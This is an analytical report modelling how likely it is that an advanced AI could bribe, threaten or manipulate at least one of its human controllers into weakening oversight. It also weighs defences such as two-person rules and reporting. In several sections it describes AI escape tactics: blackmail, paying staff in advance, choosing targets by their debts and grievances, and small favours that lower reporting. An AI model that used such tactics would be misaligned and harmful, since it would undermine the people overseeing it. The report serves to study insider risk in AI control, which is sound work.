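# Human Control of Advanced AI and the Most Susceptible Person in the Group

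## What the argument says and the terms it uses

Human control of an AI system means that people can direct it, correct it and switch it off. The people with this power are the operators who run the system, the reviewers who check its work, the engineers who maintain the software around it and the managers who decide what it may do. In this report, a *controller* is anyone who could weaken human control of an AI system by acting or failing to act. An *insider* is someone who uses their authorised access against the organisation.

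The worry about controllers grows with the ability of the system. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2018), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, describe superintelligence as general AI that greatly outstrips human cognitive capacities. Such a system might have a lot to offer the people in charge of it. *Superintelligence 8*, a reading-group guide to a chapter of Bostrom's book on the subject, lists economic productivity and social manipulation among the abilities that would help an AI take control. The first would earn it money to spend, and the second would win it support. (The same guide quotes the computer scientist Ernest Davis, who doubts that a large gain in intelligence must bring an equally large gain in power.)

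Governments now want humans to keep control of AI indefinitely. On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee that "humans must always retain control over AI systems". 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* gives his plan for a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety during Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027. Under the first of its four guardrails, AI does what people want, and people can tell when it is going wrong and step in. Burnham drew on a letter from the AI Security Institute, the government body that evaluates advanced models. According to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, the institute wrote that current safety techniques have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable evidence they will be adequate for much more capable systems. If technical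 methods cannot guarantee that an AI will never work against its controllers, human control depends heavily on the controllers themselves. The *hazard* is the chance that a failure happens in a given period if none has happened before it. Even if the hazard is small each year, it can still matter over the many decades that control would have to last.

### The two positions

People who take the first position think that most people want a limited amount, and that once an AI has offered someone that much, a larger bribe is no more tempting.

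The premise comes from Bostrom and colleagues, who write that most actors have fairly rapidly diminishing marginal utility in wealth, meaning that each further dollar is worth less to them than the one before. They find it plausible that typical individuals are the same about power. They illustrate this with a choice between certain power over one life, your own, and a 10% chance of power over ten people's lives with a 90% chance of no power at all. The expected number of lives is one either way, and they think most people would much prefer the certainty. That seems right, but it rests on intuition rather than survey data. The gamble also puts a person's control over their own life at stake, so turning it down does not show that they would refuse extra power on top of what they have. Bostrom and colleagues use the premise to argue for sharing the gains from AI widely. They do not take the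 further step of concluding that bribes would fail.

Abundance makes that step more plausible. Bostrom and colleagues imagine an economy so large that 5% of GDP would give every person a basic income of $40,000 a year plus futuristic healthcare and entertainment. Controllers in such a world would already have most of what money could buy them, so the AI would have less to offer them.

People who take the second position can grant all of this about the typical person and reply that an AI with many controllers needs only one exception. Nick Bostrom comes close to saying so in *Superintelligence* (2014), where he discusses "boxing", or keeping an AI cut off from the outside world. If the AI can persuade or trick a gatekeeper into letting it out, he writes, the strategy has failed, and "human beings are not secure systems". Holden Karnofsky, in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a post on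 his blog Cold Takes, describes AIs recruiting human allies who rent servers and buy property for them, so they can operate where nobody will shut them down. Hibbard, in *Temptation*, a short paper for a 2009 conference on general AI, wrote about the wealthy and powerful rather than people like the night-shift operator. He observed that some individuals already own a million times the average, that their wants have no obvious limit, and that they may see nothing wrong in becoming the dominant mind on the planet.

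The second position is about *tail risk*, the risk from the rare extreme members of a population rather than from its average. Both positions can be true of the same group, so the disagreement is mostly about which fact determines the outcome.

### A model of one person's choice

A person accepts an offer when its value to them exceeds the *cost of betrayal*. This cost is everything that weighs against the forbidden act, including conscience, loyalty, fear, and the risk of getting caught. The *acceptance threshold* is the smallest offer the person would accept. Someone who would refuse every offer has no threshold.

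A *bounded want* is one that a finite amount of a good can fully satisfy. An *unbounded want* is one that more of the good always satisfies further, whether the good is wealth, power or the progress of a cause.

The value of an offer of size x is v(x), and C is the person's loss from betrayal, in the same units. The person accepts when v(x) > C. If the want is bounded, v(x) rises to a maximum M and stays there. Some offer, possibly a small one, will then work if and only if M is above C.

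Suppose a reviewer wants to retire early and needs $5 million to do it. The full sum is worth 40 points to her, smaller sums are worth proportionally less, and money beyond $5 million is worth nothing. Her cost of betrayal is 90 points, most of it from conscience. She is therefore 50 points short of accepting whether the offer is $5 million or $1 billion.

Suppose an operator owes $200,000 and wants only to clear the debt. His want has a limit, like the reviewer's, but is far smaller in dollars. Clearing the whole debt is worth 60 points to him, and clearing part of it is worth proportionally less. He would lose only 30 points by betraying his employer, whom he does not much like, so he accepts any offer above $100,000.

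A third person, an engineer, has the same cost as the reviewer, 90, but her want for money is unbounded. Each tenfold increase above $10,000 adds only 20 points, so her acceptance threshold is about $316 million.

| Offer | Reviewer (cost 90) | Operator (cost 30) | Engineer (cost 90) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $150,000 | 1 point, refuses | 45 points, accepts | 24 points, refuses |
| $5 million | 40 points, refuses | 60 points, accepts | 54 points, refuses |
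| $1 billion | 40 points, refuses | 60 points, accepts | 100 points, accepts |

The engineer is in the table because it is easy to mistake diminishing returns for a ceiling. Hers diminish fast and she still has a price, one that few human bribers could pay. The *least bounded controller* is the member of a group whose wants go on growing furthest as the offer grows, and in this group that is the engineer. (The opposite case exists too. If the first million is worth 20 points, the second 10, the third 5 and so on, more money always helps but the total never passes 40. Such a want is unbounded by the definition above, and with a cost of 90 it is harmless.)

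How much an offer tempts a person depends largely on how far below their maximum utility they already are. Bostrom uses this idea in a scheme for controlling AIs that also applies fairly well to people. He imagines an AI with a bounded utility function that gets 99% of its maximum utility from the first reward token, 99% of what remains from the second, and so on. Defecting carries at least a 2% risk of forfeiting the next token, while cooperating carries less than 1%. If we suppose that an AI which forfeits the token gets nothing, defecting is worth at most 0.98 of the maximum. Cooperating is worth more than 0.99 × 0.99, or 0.9801, so the AI cooperates. A well-paid and contented controller similarly has plenty to lose and little to gain. The indebted operator has more to gain, but his employer could remove the AI's best offer by paying off his $200,000 debt first.

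### People who want little and can still be moved

A *susceptible person* is a controller who would do the forbidden act for some inducement that someone could actually offer. The operator is susceptible despite wanting very little. Several other kinds of inducement also don't depend on the person having an unlimited appetite.

Threats are the clearest case. Karnofsky lists blackmail and threats among the ways AIs could recruit human allies, along with manipulation, deception and genuine promises. A threat works by making refusal worse, so it can still work on a person whose possible gains are limited.

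Affection can also make a person susceptible. *Interstellar communication. IX. Message decontamination is impossible* (2018), a paper about the dangers of messages from extraterrestrials, describes a hypothetical captive AI that talks every night with a guard whose daughter is dying of cancer. The guard may want nothing for himself, and his want is bounded, since one healthy child would satisfy it. Even so, her recovery could matter more to him than almost anything he would lose by betrayal.

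Grievance affects the other side of the inequality by reducing the controller's loyalty. If a controller comes to feel cheated by the organisation, an offer that failed last year might succeed this year even if it is no larger.

Conviction can remove the limits on what a controller wants and also remove their moral objection to betrayal. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, an essay on what people would do with the vast wealth that advanced AI might create, argues that self-interested wants usually run into rapidly diminishing returns, while altruistic and ideological ones may diminish slowly or not at all. A controller who lives in a small flat and cares only about a cause may therefore have the least limited wants of anyone in the group. The cause might even be the AI's own freedom. Karnofsky says one of the questions he hears most often is whether an AI victory would be fine, given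 that AIs may have rights. A controller who thinks it would be fine has a moral reason to betray the group.

Forethought also points out that selfish wants can be unbounded. Some people might want to own galaxies as collector's items, or to have more galaxy-sized art than a rival has. Its figures on billionaires are weak evidence about what very rich people want. At a 5% real return, billionaires' $16 trillion would yield about $800 billion a year, and they give away around $50 billion a year, or 6% of that yield. People this rich therefore keep most of what they have, but habit or a plan to give later would explain that about as well as a desire for more.

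A person can also have unbounded wants without being susceptible. For example, a controller whose main cause is human control of AI always wants more of that control, but the AI cannot offer it in a trade.

Finally, some people need no inducement because they do not know that they are betraying anyone. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio et al., 2025) describes an AI that builds up trust with a person and then nudges them towards whichever of two actions suits its plan.

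### What the "one exception" argument needs

The argument depends on five premises, and it fails if any of them is false.

1. People differ, so that at least one controller has a threshold within the AI's reach. How likely this is depends on the *base rate*, the share of a population that has the trait in question, and on the number of controllers, since small individual chances add up across a large group.
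2. The susceptible person has enough access. Bostrom's gatekeepers are the programmers during development and the system's owner during operation. Organisations attack this premise by checking people before they get access and removing them afterwards. *Decertification*, for instance, is the removal of a person from nuclear weapons duty after a finding of unreliability.
3. That person and the offer meet. The AI has to work out whom to approach, and Bengio and colleagues note that an attempt on someone hard to persuade may leak part of the plan. It also needs a channel. Bostrom suggests allowing the AI only plain text, or only yes-or-no answers, and it would be difficult to negotiate a bribe in single bits.
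4. The controller believes the offer.
5. One person is enough. A *several-person rule*, which requires two or more people to take part in a critical act, is a direct attack on this premise.

Bostrom treats disloyal employees as a separate problem from controlling the AI itself. He regards disloyalty as an old problem between humans, with known remedies such as background checks and several independent monitors, and says that controlling a superintelligence needs new techniques. Bribery by an AI combines the two problems. The old remedies still apply, but the AI may be far better at recruiting people than any foreign intelligence service. Bostrom also warns that the remedies require staff and time, and that projects in a close race may skimp on them.

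### Would anyone believe the offer?

The fourth premise looks like the weakest of the five. In *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that humanity should not let an AI grow into a superintelligence in exchange for a share of the universe. The AI probably would not value promise-keeping for its own sake, because human honour is a by-product of human evolution. It would also have no practical reason to keep its promise once nobody could punish it. Even if the AI were sincere, people could not tell whether its commitment would survive into superintelligence.

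They compare the situation to buying a used car for $8,000 when a working car is worth $10,000 to you and a broken one is worth nothing. Buying it makes sense only if you are more than 80% sure the car works, and a seller who knows you cannot check will offer you a broken one.

The value of a bribe must be discounted in the same way. If a controller thinks the AI will pay with probability p, the condition for accepting becomes p × v(x) > C. The operator then accepts only if he thinks he has a better than even chance of receiving his $200,000. Doubling the promise doesn't help persuade him, because he has no use for the extra money. A bigger promise can make up for the engineer's doubts, but at even odds she needs an offer worth more than 180 points, which on her scale is over $10 trillion. A promise of $10 trillion is also harder to believe than a promise of $316 million. Doubt about payment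 therefore protects better than it first appears to, even when a controller's wants are unbounded.

This reasoning about humanity's bargain with an AI only partly applies to a bargain with one controller. An AI still under control may need the same person again, which gives it a selfish reason to return small favours. Yudkowsky and Soares accept this logic for repeated dealings, except in the last round, when one side no longer has to fear retaliation. They also accept that weaker AIs may keep deals. The least trustworthy promises are therefore those that fall due after the AI is free.

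A larger gap is that Yudkowsky and Soares show what people ought to believe, while the premise is about what one person does believe. They say themselves that humans do not look hard to fool on this subject. One of their historical examples is Mir Jafar, who commanded Bengal's forces in the eighteenth century. The East India Company offered to help him become Nawab, and soon afterwards the Company effectively ruled Bengal.

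Payment in advance removes the doubt about whether the money will come. Karnofsky suggests that AIs could give their allies valuable intellectual property and instructions for making lots of money, which a recipient could test before doing anything in return. But the AI must then trust the controller, who can take the money and report the approach. To reduce that risk, the AI could pay in instalments or use the first payment to blackmail the controller. The AI also needs something to pay with. If it can already move money in the outside world, it is already partly outside its controllers' control, although it might be able to pass useful information through an ordinary work channel.

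Paying a controller in advance also doesn't settle what the AI will do once it is freed. A controller who expects it to kill everyone has no use for the money, and that fear adds greatly to their cost of betrayal. Advance payment works on people who think the danger is exaggerated or the favour is minor.

An AI can clear a controller's debt or provide a treatment before the controller does anything. It cannot give the controller a galaxy or power over a country until it has escaped. The controller whose wants are least bounded therefore has to take the largest share of the offer on trust, while the guard with the sick daughter could receive everything he was offered before he helps.

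## The probability that at least one person in a group would accept

The first premise of the "one exception" argument is that at least one controller is susceptible. Let p be the share of susceptible people in the population the controllers come from, and n the number of controllers who could do the forbidden act.

A controller picked at random has a 1 − p chance of not being susceptible. Suppose that people are independent, so that learning about one of them tells you nothing about the others. The chance that all n are safe is then 1 − p multiplied by itself n times, or (1 − p)^n. The chance that at least one is susceptible is whatever remains:

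1 − (1 − p)^n

| Controllers with access | p = 1 in 100,000 | p = 1 in 1,000 | p = 1 in 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.01% | 1% | 10% |
| 100 | 0.1% | 10% | 63% |
| 1,000 | 1% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 3,000 | 3% | 95% | over 99.9% |

Nobody knows p for the people who control advanced AI, so 1 in 1,000 is only an illustration. When p is small, the result depends almost entirely on n × p, the expected number of susceptible people in the group. If that number is 1, the chance of at least one susceptible person is 63%. To keep the chance down to 1%, the expected number must be about 0.01.

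The formula does not include what most people want. Suppose two labs have 1,000 controllers each, and the typical controller would be satisfied with $1 million at one lab and $50 million at the other. If 1 in 1,000 people is susceptible at both labs, each lab has a 63% chance of having at least one susceptible controller. People's limited wants protect a group only if they keep p well below 1/n. Bribes could therefore fail with a night shift of ten but succeed at a company of 3,000 drawn from the same population.

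This overstates the case a little, because ordinary people and rare exceptions often belong to one distribution. Suppose people's reluctance to betray follows a bell curve, with the susceptible 1 in 1,000 at the bottom. If better pay or a better workplace raised everyone's reluctance by half a standard deviation, the susceptible share would fall to about 1 in 6,000, and the chance that at least one of 1,000 people would accept would fall from 63% to 15%. Improving conditions for ordinary staff can thus reduce tail risk a lot if the people in the tail respond like everyone else, but a controller who wants to free the AI on principle may not care about a pay rise.

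The number of people with enough access can be far smaller than the number of employees. If only 20 people at a lab of 3,000 could release the system, the risk at p = 1 in 1,000 is 2%. At the other extreme, the political scientist Scott Sagan cites a count of 5.1 million Americans with security clearances in 2014 in Stanford News' *Insider threats often go undetected in high-security organizations, Stanford scholar finds*. In a pool that large, the chance of at least one susceptible person is above 99% even if p is one in a million. Sagan adds that vetting often becomes less reliable as more people need clearances. Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, raises the same concern about nuclear guards, because pressure to hire quickly can weaken background checks. In both cases p rises with n, so a calculation that holds p fixed will understate the danger of rapid growth.

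The formula also leaves out whether the offer reaches the person and whether they believe it. If the AI gets a believable offer to a susceptible person only one time in ten, p becomes p/10, and the 63% drops to just under 10%.

### Larger offers

The susceptible share depends on how much the AI can offer. Let F(x) be the share of people whose acceptance threshold is x or less. If the AI offers x to everyone in a group of n people, at least one will accept when x meets or exceeds the lowest threshold in the group. The probability of this is 1 − (1 − F(x))^n.

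As the offer grows, F(x) can only rise or stay level, and it stops rising for good when only people who refuse everything remain. If those people are a share R of the population, no offer can push the risk above 1 − R^n. The shares in this example are invented, with 99% of people refusing everything:

| Offer | Share who would accept | Risk with 100 controllers | Risk with 1,000 controllers |
|---|---|---|---|
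| $100,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 10% |
| $10 million | 1 in 1,000 | 10% | 63% |
| $1 billion | 1 in 100 | 63% | over 99.9% |
| $1 trillion | 1 in 100 | 63% | over 99.9% |

Bounded wants make F(x) level off early. Once an offer is big enough to satisfy everyone whose wants are limited, a bigger one can win over only people who still want more. If there are very few of them, an AI with a trillion dollars has little advantage over a criminal with ten million. This supports the first position, but the group's safety depends on how high F(x) is when it levels off. If F(x) stays at 1 in 1,000 from $10 million onwards, a group of 1,000 still has a 63% chance of including at least one person who would accept.

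The share who refuse everything, R, also depends on the kind of inducement. Threats can sway some people whom no amount of money would, so R is smaller for an AI that can try several kinds of inducement than for one that can only offer money.

### Exceptions who mean well

Someone in a group may also accept because of an honest mistake. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, derive the same formula for people who all want the common good. Each person estimates the value of an initiative, with a random error, and goes ahead if the estimate is positive. Suppose the true value is −1 and the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. Each person then has a 16% chance of wrongly judging the initiative worthwhile, and in a group of four the chance that someone goes ahead is about 50%. As the group grows, the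 highest estimate, which determines whether anyone goes ahead, tends to rise further above the true value, even though the average estimate tends to get closer to it.

When controllers ask themselves whether an AI deserves its freedom, the share who reach the wrong answer could be much larger than the share who would take a bribe, because people often get hard questions wrong.

With a majority vote, the outcome would again depend on the typical person's judgment. With five people and the same numbers, the chance that at least one misjudges the initiative is 58%, while the chance that a majority does is 3%. Bostrom and colleagues recommend voting as one way to counter the unilateralist's curse. Voting works for people who will accept the result, but a bribed controller has no reason to accept it.

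Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, studied public goods whose total supply equals the smallest individual contribution, as when each person looks after one link of a chain. Human control is a good of this kind if any one controller can give it away. Hirshleifer found that people undersupply such goods less than ordinary public goods, presumably because nobody can leave the work to others. This is reassuring about laziness among controllers who want to keep control, but we can infer little from it about a controller who has come to prefer what the AI is offering.

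### Requiring two people

In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), Sagan warned that adding guards at nuclear sites could make them less secure, partly because any new guard might turn out to be an insider. Ghaffarzadegan illustrates this in *How a System Backfires* with aircraft engines. Extra engines make it less likely that all of them fail, but more likely that at least one catches fire and destroys the plane. Bunn accepts the point but replies that extra people also make a two-person rule possible, which a very small team may not have enough staff for. He notes that Russia's nuclear weapons guards work under a three-person rule.

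How much a two-person rule helps depends on who can pair up with whom. Take 1,000 controllers again, with p = 1 in 1,000. If any two of them can do the forbidden act together, the AI needs at least two susceptible people in the group. The chance of none is 36.8%, and the chance of exactly one, np(1 − p)^(n − 1), is also 36.8%, so the chance of two or more is 26%. If the act instead requires three people, and any three can do it, the chance that the group has enough susceptible people is 8%.

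Now suppose that the employer divides the 1,000 people into 500 fixed pairs, and only the two members of a pair can act together. The probability that both members of a given pair are susceptible is p², or one in a million. Across 500 pairs the risk is 0.05%, about 500 times lower than when any two people can act together, because 1,000 people can form 499,500 pairs and the employer allows only 500 of them. A rule that lets a susceptible controller look for a willing partner gives up most of this protection.

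When controllers work in fixed pairs, the typical person's limited wants do protect the group. A susceptible controller's partner is an ordinary colleague 999 times out of 1,000, and the AI has to persuade that particular colleague too.

Requiring two people to agree before loosening control of an AI makes betrayal harder, but requiring both to agree before switching it off makes betrayal easier, because one susceptible person can block the shutdown by doing nothing. For a single pair, the chance of a block is about 0.2% if both must agree to the shutdown and one in a million if either can order it alone. Bostrom and colleagues treat this kind of blocking as a version of the unilateralist's curse in which one person can prevent an action rather than take it, as with vetoes in the UN Security Council.

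### Controllers who report an approach

So far we have assumed that a refused offer has no consequences for the AI. Suppose instead that the AI approaches people one at a time, that anyone who refuses reports the approach with probability r, and that a report ends the attempt. This last assumption requires managers to take the report seriously.

Each approach has three possible outcomes. The person accepts, with probability p, or refuses and reports it, with probability (1 − p)r, or refuses and says nothing, in which case the AI moves on to someone else. Silent refusals only lead to another try, so they do not affect whether an acceptance or a report is likely to come first. The chance that the AI succeeds before anyone reports it is therefore

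p / (p + (1 − p)r)

With p = 1 in 1,000 and r = 5%, the AI would have a 2% chance of succeeding before it got caught, and it would make about 20 approaches on average before one or the other happened. With the same p, its chance of succeeding would be 9% if r were 1%, and 0.2% if r were 50%.

The formula assumes that the AI never runs out of people to approach, so the risk stays at or below 2% however many controllers there are. Without reporting, it was 95% for 3,000 people. The typical controller's behavior matters a great deal, because r describes what ordinary people do after they refuse. Even a modest willingness to report gives strong protection if it is much more common than susceptibility.

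Data on workplace fraud give some idea of how often colleagues speak up. The fraud examiners' association ACFE covers 2,402 cases in its report *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026). Tips uncovered 43% of the frauds, and 55% of tips came from employees, so employees' tips uncovered roughly a quarter of the frauds. Half of the frauds had lasted a year or more before they were detected. These figures can't be used to estimate r because they exclude undiscovered frauds and don't show how many people knew and kept quiet.

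Hirshleifer found that undersupply gets worse for "best-shot" goods, where only the largest contribution counts. This is a reason to expect too little reporting in some situations. If ten people notice that a colleague is behaving oddly, one report is enough, so each of them may leave it to the others. A person the AI approaches in private has less reason to rely on others, because they may be the only one who knows.

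Susceptible people who volunteer are one of two things that could remove the protection that reporting provides. If a controller goes to the AI first, the AI does not have to risk any failed approaches, and its chance of success again depends on the size of the group. If half of all susceptible people would volunteer, the risk for a group of 1,000 controllers is 39%.

An AI that can recognise susceptible people in advance is more likely to succeed. Its odds of success are the odds that a given target is susceptible, divided by r, the chance that a target who isn't susceptible reports the approach. If targets are random, 1 in 1,000 is susceptible and r is 5%, the odds are about 1 to 50. If 1 in 20 of the AI's chosen targets is susceptible, its chance of success rises to 51%, and if half are, it rises to 95%. Such a rare trait is difficult to detect, as employers who screen staff find. However,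 an AI that works with its controllers every day might learn a lot about their debts, complaints and opinions of AI. It could also lower r by starting with small favours that hardly anyone would think worth reporting.

### When susceptible people cluster

The calculations above assume that controllers are independent, which is probably false because colleagues share managers, grievances and friends. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* includes the case of Indira Gandhi, the Indian prime minister killed by two of her own guards in 1984. Both guards were Sikhs, and the army had attacked the Sikhs' holiest temple a few months earlier.

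The fraud data support the same conclusion. If dishonest employees were rare and independent, frauds with three or more participants would be much rarer than frauds with two. ACFE found one perpetrator in 51% of cases, two in 18% and three or more in 31%. However, only 48% of the accomplices were fellow employees, and most of the rest were vendors or customers. Each examiner also described the largest case they had investigated, and frauds by bigger groups cost more, so the sample probably overrepresents frauds by bigger groups.

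Dishonesty may also spread between colleagues. *Is Fraud Contagious?* (Dimmock, Gerken and Graham, 2015) studied 483 mergers of American financial advisory firms. When two firms merge, their branches in the same city often combine. Some advisers then gain co-workers with a history of fraud, while advisers at the same firm's other branches do not. Those who gained such co-workers were more likely to commit fraud over the next three years, and the effect was stronger between people of similar age or the same ethnicity. Because the comparison is between branches of one firm, dishonest people choosing the same employer can't easily explain the result. Research on police misconduct has had mixed results. Dishonesty clusters whether colleagues corrupt each other, choose each other or react to the same bad manager, so the cause makes no difference to a group's risk.

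Clustering lowers the risk that at least one person is susceptible and raises the risk that both members of a pair are. If each of two people is susceptible with probability p, and clustering raises the chance that both are from p² to p² + c, then the chance that at least one is falls by the same amount, from 2p − p² to 2p − p² − c.

Esary, Proschan and Walkup (1966), in *A Multivariate Notion of Association, with a Reliability Application*, proved a version of this for groups of any size. If yes-or-no variables are "associated", a strong form of tending to move together, the chance that they are all "yes" is at least as high as it would be under independence, and so is the chance that they are all "no". So if susceptibility is associated across people, the chance that at least one person is susceptible is no higher than it would be under independence. Huseby and Dahl, in *STK3405*, a set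 of lecture slides from the University of Oslo, apply the result to engineering. Anyone who wrongly assumes independence will underestimate the reliability of a system that fails when any one part fails, and overestimate the reliability of a system that fails only when every part does.

The two effects can differ greatly in size. In the next table, p stays at 1 in 1,000 for 1,000 controllers and only the clustering varies. In the second column of figures, the partner of a susceptible person is also susceptible 10% of the time. In the last column, people work in teams of ten whose members are either all susceptible or all safe, and the employer forms pairs within teams.

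| What the AI needs | Independent | Partners alike 10% of the time | Partners always alike | Teams of ten always alike |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any one person | 63% | 61% | 39% | 10% |
| Any two people | 26% | 27% | 39% | 10% |
| Both members of a fixed pair | 0.05% | 5% | 39% | 10% |

Mild clustering barely reduces the risk that at least one person would accept, but it makes the risk from a fixed pair about 100 times higher. The risk that at least two people in the group would accept can rise or fall. An organisation that relies on a two-person rule therefore has much more reason to worry about friendships and shared loyalties than one where a single person can do the damage alone.

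Employers can reduce the risk from clusters within teams by pairing each controller with someone from an unrelated team. The risk from fixed pairs then returns to at most 0.05%, even when every team is all susceptible or all safe. Pairing strangers does not help against a grievance that affects the whole organisation. Suppose nobody is susceptible in nine years out of ten, and in the tenth a hated round of layoffs makes 1% of the staff susceptible. The average is still 1 in 1,000. In a randomly chosen year, the one-person risk for 1,000 controllers is 10%, which is lower than under independence, but the risk from fixed pairs is 0.5%, which is ten times higher. All of that risk falls in the year of the layoffs, when the chance of a susceptible pair is about 5% however the employer arranges the pairs.

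## Surveys of how much money people want

The first position depends on the premise that most people's wants are limited. Researchers can test this for money by asking people how much they want. In *Evidence from 33 countries challenges the assumption of unlimited wants*, Bain and Bongiorno (2022) asked this question of 7,860 people in 42 community samples from 33 countries.

The two psychologists asked people to imagine their "absolutely ideal life" and how much money they would want in it. Each person then picked one of eight hypothetical lotteries, all with the same chance of winning. The prizes started at $10,000 and increased tenfold at each step to $100 billion, which at the time would have made the winner the richest person in the world. *How much money do people want to achieve their ideal life?* (Bain, 2022) explains that people rarely get money without effort or risk. If they had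 pictured the long hours, risky investments or crimes that might be needed to get rich, their answers might have changed.

In 86% of the countries, most people chose $10 million or less. In India and Russia, most chose $1 million or less. The share who chose $100 billion ranged from 8% in China to 39% in Indonesia, and was 32% in the United States, according to Reynolds (2022) in *Most of us don’t have a desire for unlimited wealth*. Bain, in *Is modern economics built on a lie?*, puts it at under 25% overall. Reynolds also reports that answers peaked between $1 million and $10 million, then fell until hardly anyone chose $1 billion, but a large group chose the maximum. People seem to fall into two groups, those with a figure in mind and those who want as much as they can get.

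The people who chose the maximum tended to be younger and to live in cities, and they placed more value on power, success and independence. Gender, education and social class made no meaningful difference. The choice was more common in countries that accept inequality and put the group before the individual, although Bath Spa University's *Who wants to be a billionaire?* (2022) points out that China has both traits and few people with unlimited wants. A country's level of economic development made no clear difference, which is mild evidence against the hope that abundance will make unlimited wants rarer.

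Other evidence also suggests that many people's wants have limits: in an American survey that ran for 16 years, about a third of people had no unfulfilled economic wants, according to Bain and Bongiorno (2024), in *Are people’s economic wants insatiable?*

### Wanting $100 billion and accepting a bribe

The lottery study supports both positions at once. Most people named a limit, and the minority who didn't is so large that almost any group will include some of them. At the American share of 32%, ten people picked at random would include at least one who wants the maximum 98% of the time. At China's 8%, the figure is still 57%. (AI staff are not a random sample, and who chooses that work is a separate question.)

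These percentages are not sound estimates of p, the share of susceptible people, because the choice was hypothetical, required no sacrifice, and involved no wrongdoing. Any bank with a few hundred employees probably has dozens who would choose the $100 billion option, and presumably most of them never steal from it. If nearly every group has a member who always wants more money, then most groups must be protected most of the time by what members would lose if they betrayed the group, which the lottery left out by design.

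The survey answers are a poor measure of susceptibility, as the three controllers from the first section show. The engineer would choose $100 billion and the reviewer perhaps $10 million, while $1 million would be plenty for the operator, who only wants to clear his debt. By the survey's measure, the operator would seem among the most contented people in the sample, but he is the easiest of the three to bribe.

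Even as a measure of wants, the lottery could overstate or understate them. Someone who wants only $10 million loses nothing by choosing $100 billion, since they can ignore the rest, so some people who chose the maximum may have limited wants. Everyone who chose $10 million turned down a larger prize with the same odds. Perhaps they thought great wealth would be a burden, but they may also have wanted to sound modest, which is easier when no real money is involved.

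A limit of $10 million is also not very reassuring in itself. Most controllers probably have far less than that, so an AI could offer them a lot of money before more stops mattering to them.

### Income and happiness

If extra money stopped making people happier above some level of income, that would be a reason to expect their wants to stop growing there too. In 2010 Daniel Kahneman and Angus Deaton reported that, in a large American survey, people's day-to-day happiness rose with household income up to about $75,000 a year and then levelled off. In 2021 Matthew Killingsworth reported that it did not level off. He had used smartphone prompts to ask 33,391 employed American adults how they felt at that moment, typically three times a day for several weeks. Average happiness rose with the logarithm of income, so each doubling of income went with about the same gain in happiness. The engineer's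 want for money also has diminishing returns and no ceiling.

Kahneman and Killingsworth then reanalysed the smartphone data together, with Barbara Mellers as facilitator. *Income and emotional well-being* (Killingsworth, Kahneman and Mellers, 2023) compared people at the same rank of happiness across income groups. Among the least happy 15–20%, happiness rose with income up to $100,000 and hardly at all beyond it. Among those in the middle of the happiness range, it kept rising steadily. Among the happiest 30%, it rose faster above $100,000 than below.

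These differences are small because income has only a small effect on happiness. The median person in a household with an income of $250,000 was about 5 points happier, on a 100-point scale, than the median person in one with $15,000, or roughly 4 points for each tenfold rise in income. If that trend continued, someone with an income of $200 million a year would be about 12 points happier than someone with $200,000. In the 2010 data, a fourfold difference in income had less than a third of the effect of a headache.

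Later researchers have used the same smartphone data to argue for and against a ceiling. Killingsworth and colleagues took their $100,000 threshold from the 2010 study, adjusted for inflation. Bennedsen (2024), in *Income and emotional well-being*, instead estimated the threshold from the data and found a plateau above about $200,000, for happy and unhappy people alike. But his model allows happiness to jump at the threshold. When Derlin, Keldenich and Knabe (2026) removed the jump in *Connecting the dots*, average happiness kept rising above $200,000. The best-fitting threshold moved up to $500,000, and only one income bracket lies above that. Arslan (2024), in *The miseries that remain may yet be alleviated*, doubts even the levelling off among the least happy, because a straight line fits the data for that group about as well.

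Ordinary surveys include few rich people, so Killingsworth's *Money and Happiness* (2024) compared 33,269 Americans with two wealthy samples of 49 and 2,129 people. On a 7-point scale of life satisfaction, people on low incomes averaged just above 4 and the wealthy close to 6, according to Knowledge at Wharton's *Can money buy happiness for millionaires*. Life satisfaction is a judgement about one's life as a whole, so this comparison does not directly extend the smartphone results. It also cannot show that the money caused the satisfaction. The link may depend on the kind of society too. *High life satisfaction reported among small-scale societies with low incomes* found that people in some small-scale societies with very little money are about as satisfied as people in the richest countries.

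The evidence suggests that most people's happiness doesn't stop rising at an income of $75,000 or $100,000 a year. It is unknown whether it stops at a much higher income. At a 5% return, the $10 million that satisfied most people in the lottery study would yield $500,000 a year, which is about the highest income the smartphone data cover. Nobody has measured how offers as large as a superintelligent AI's would affect happiness. People can also want things that don't make them happier, so they might still want more even if their happiness had stopped rising.

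It would be particularly risky to conclude that unhappy controllers are immune to large bribes. Rohrer and Wenz (2024), in *Inappropriate causal assumptions underlie Killingsworth, Kahneman, and Mellers’ conclusions*, point out that the least happy 15% at one income are not the same people as the least happy 15% at another. Someone miserable on $100,000 might have average happiness on $1 million if money could solve their problem.

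### Wants that money surveys miss

Killingsworth and colleagues suggest that the unhappiness that remains at incomes above $100,000 may be a kind that money does little to relieve, such as heartbreak, bereavement or clinical depression. A human briber can't do much about these either. But an AI with far better medicine than ours might be able to cure the depression, and so tempt a controller who had no use for its money.

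Longer life may be the most widely shared want of this kind. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) studied how much risk of extinction a society should accept in return for growth. His simplest model assumes, for illustration, that AI raises growth to 10% a year and brings a 1% chance of extinction each year. If the value of consumption rises with its logarithm, society should run the AI for 40 years, accepting a one-in-three risk of extinction for a 55-fold rise in consumption. If the value approaches a ceiling instead, the acceptable risk can fall to 4%. But if AI also halved death rates, the acceptable risk would rise again to 25% or more, as Jones explains in *At what point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise?*, an article from SIEPR, a Stanford economics institute.

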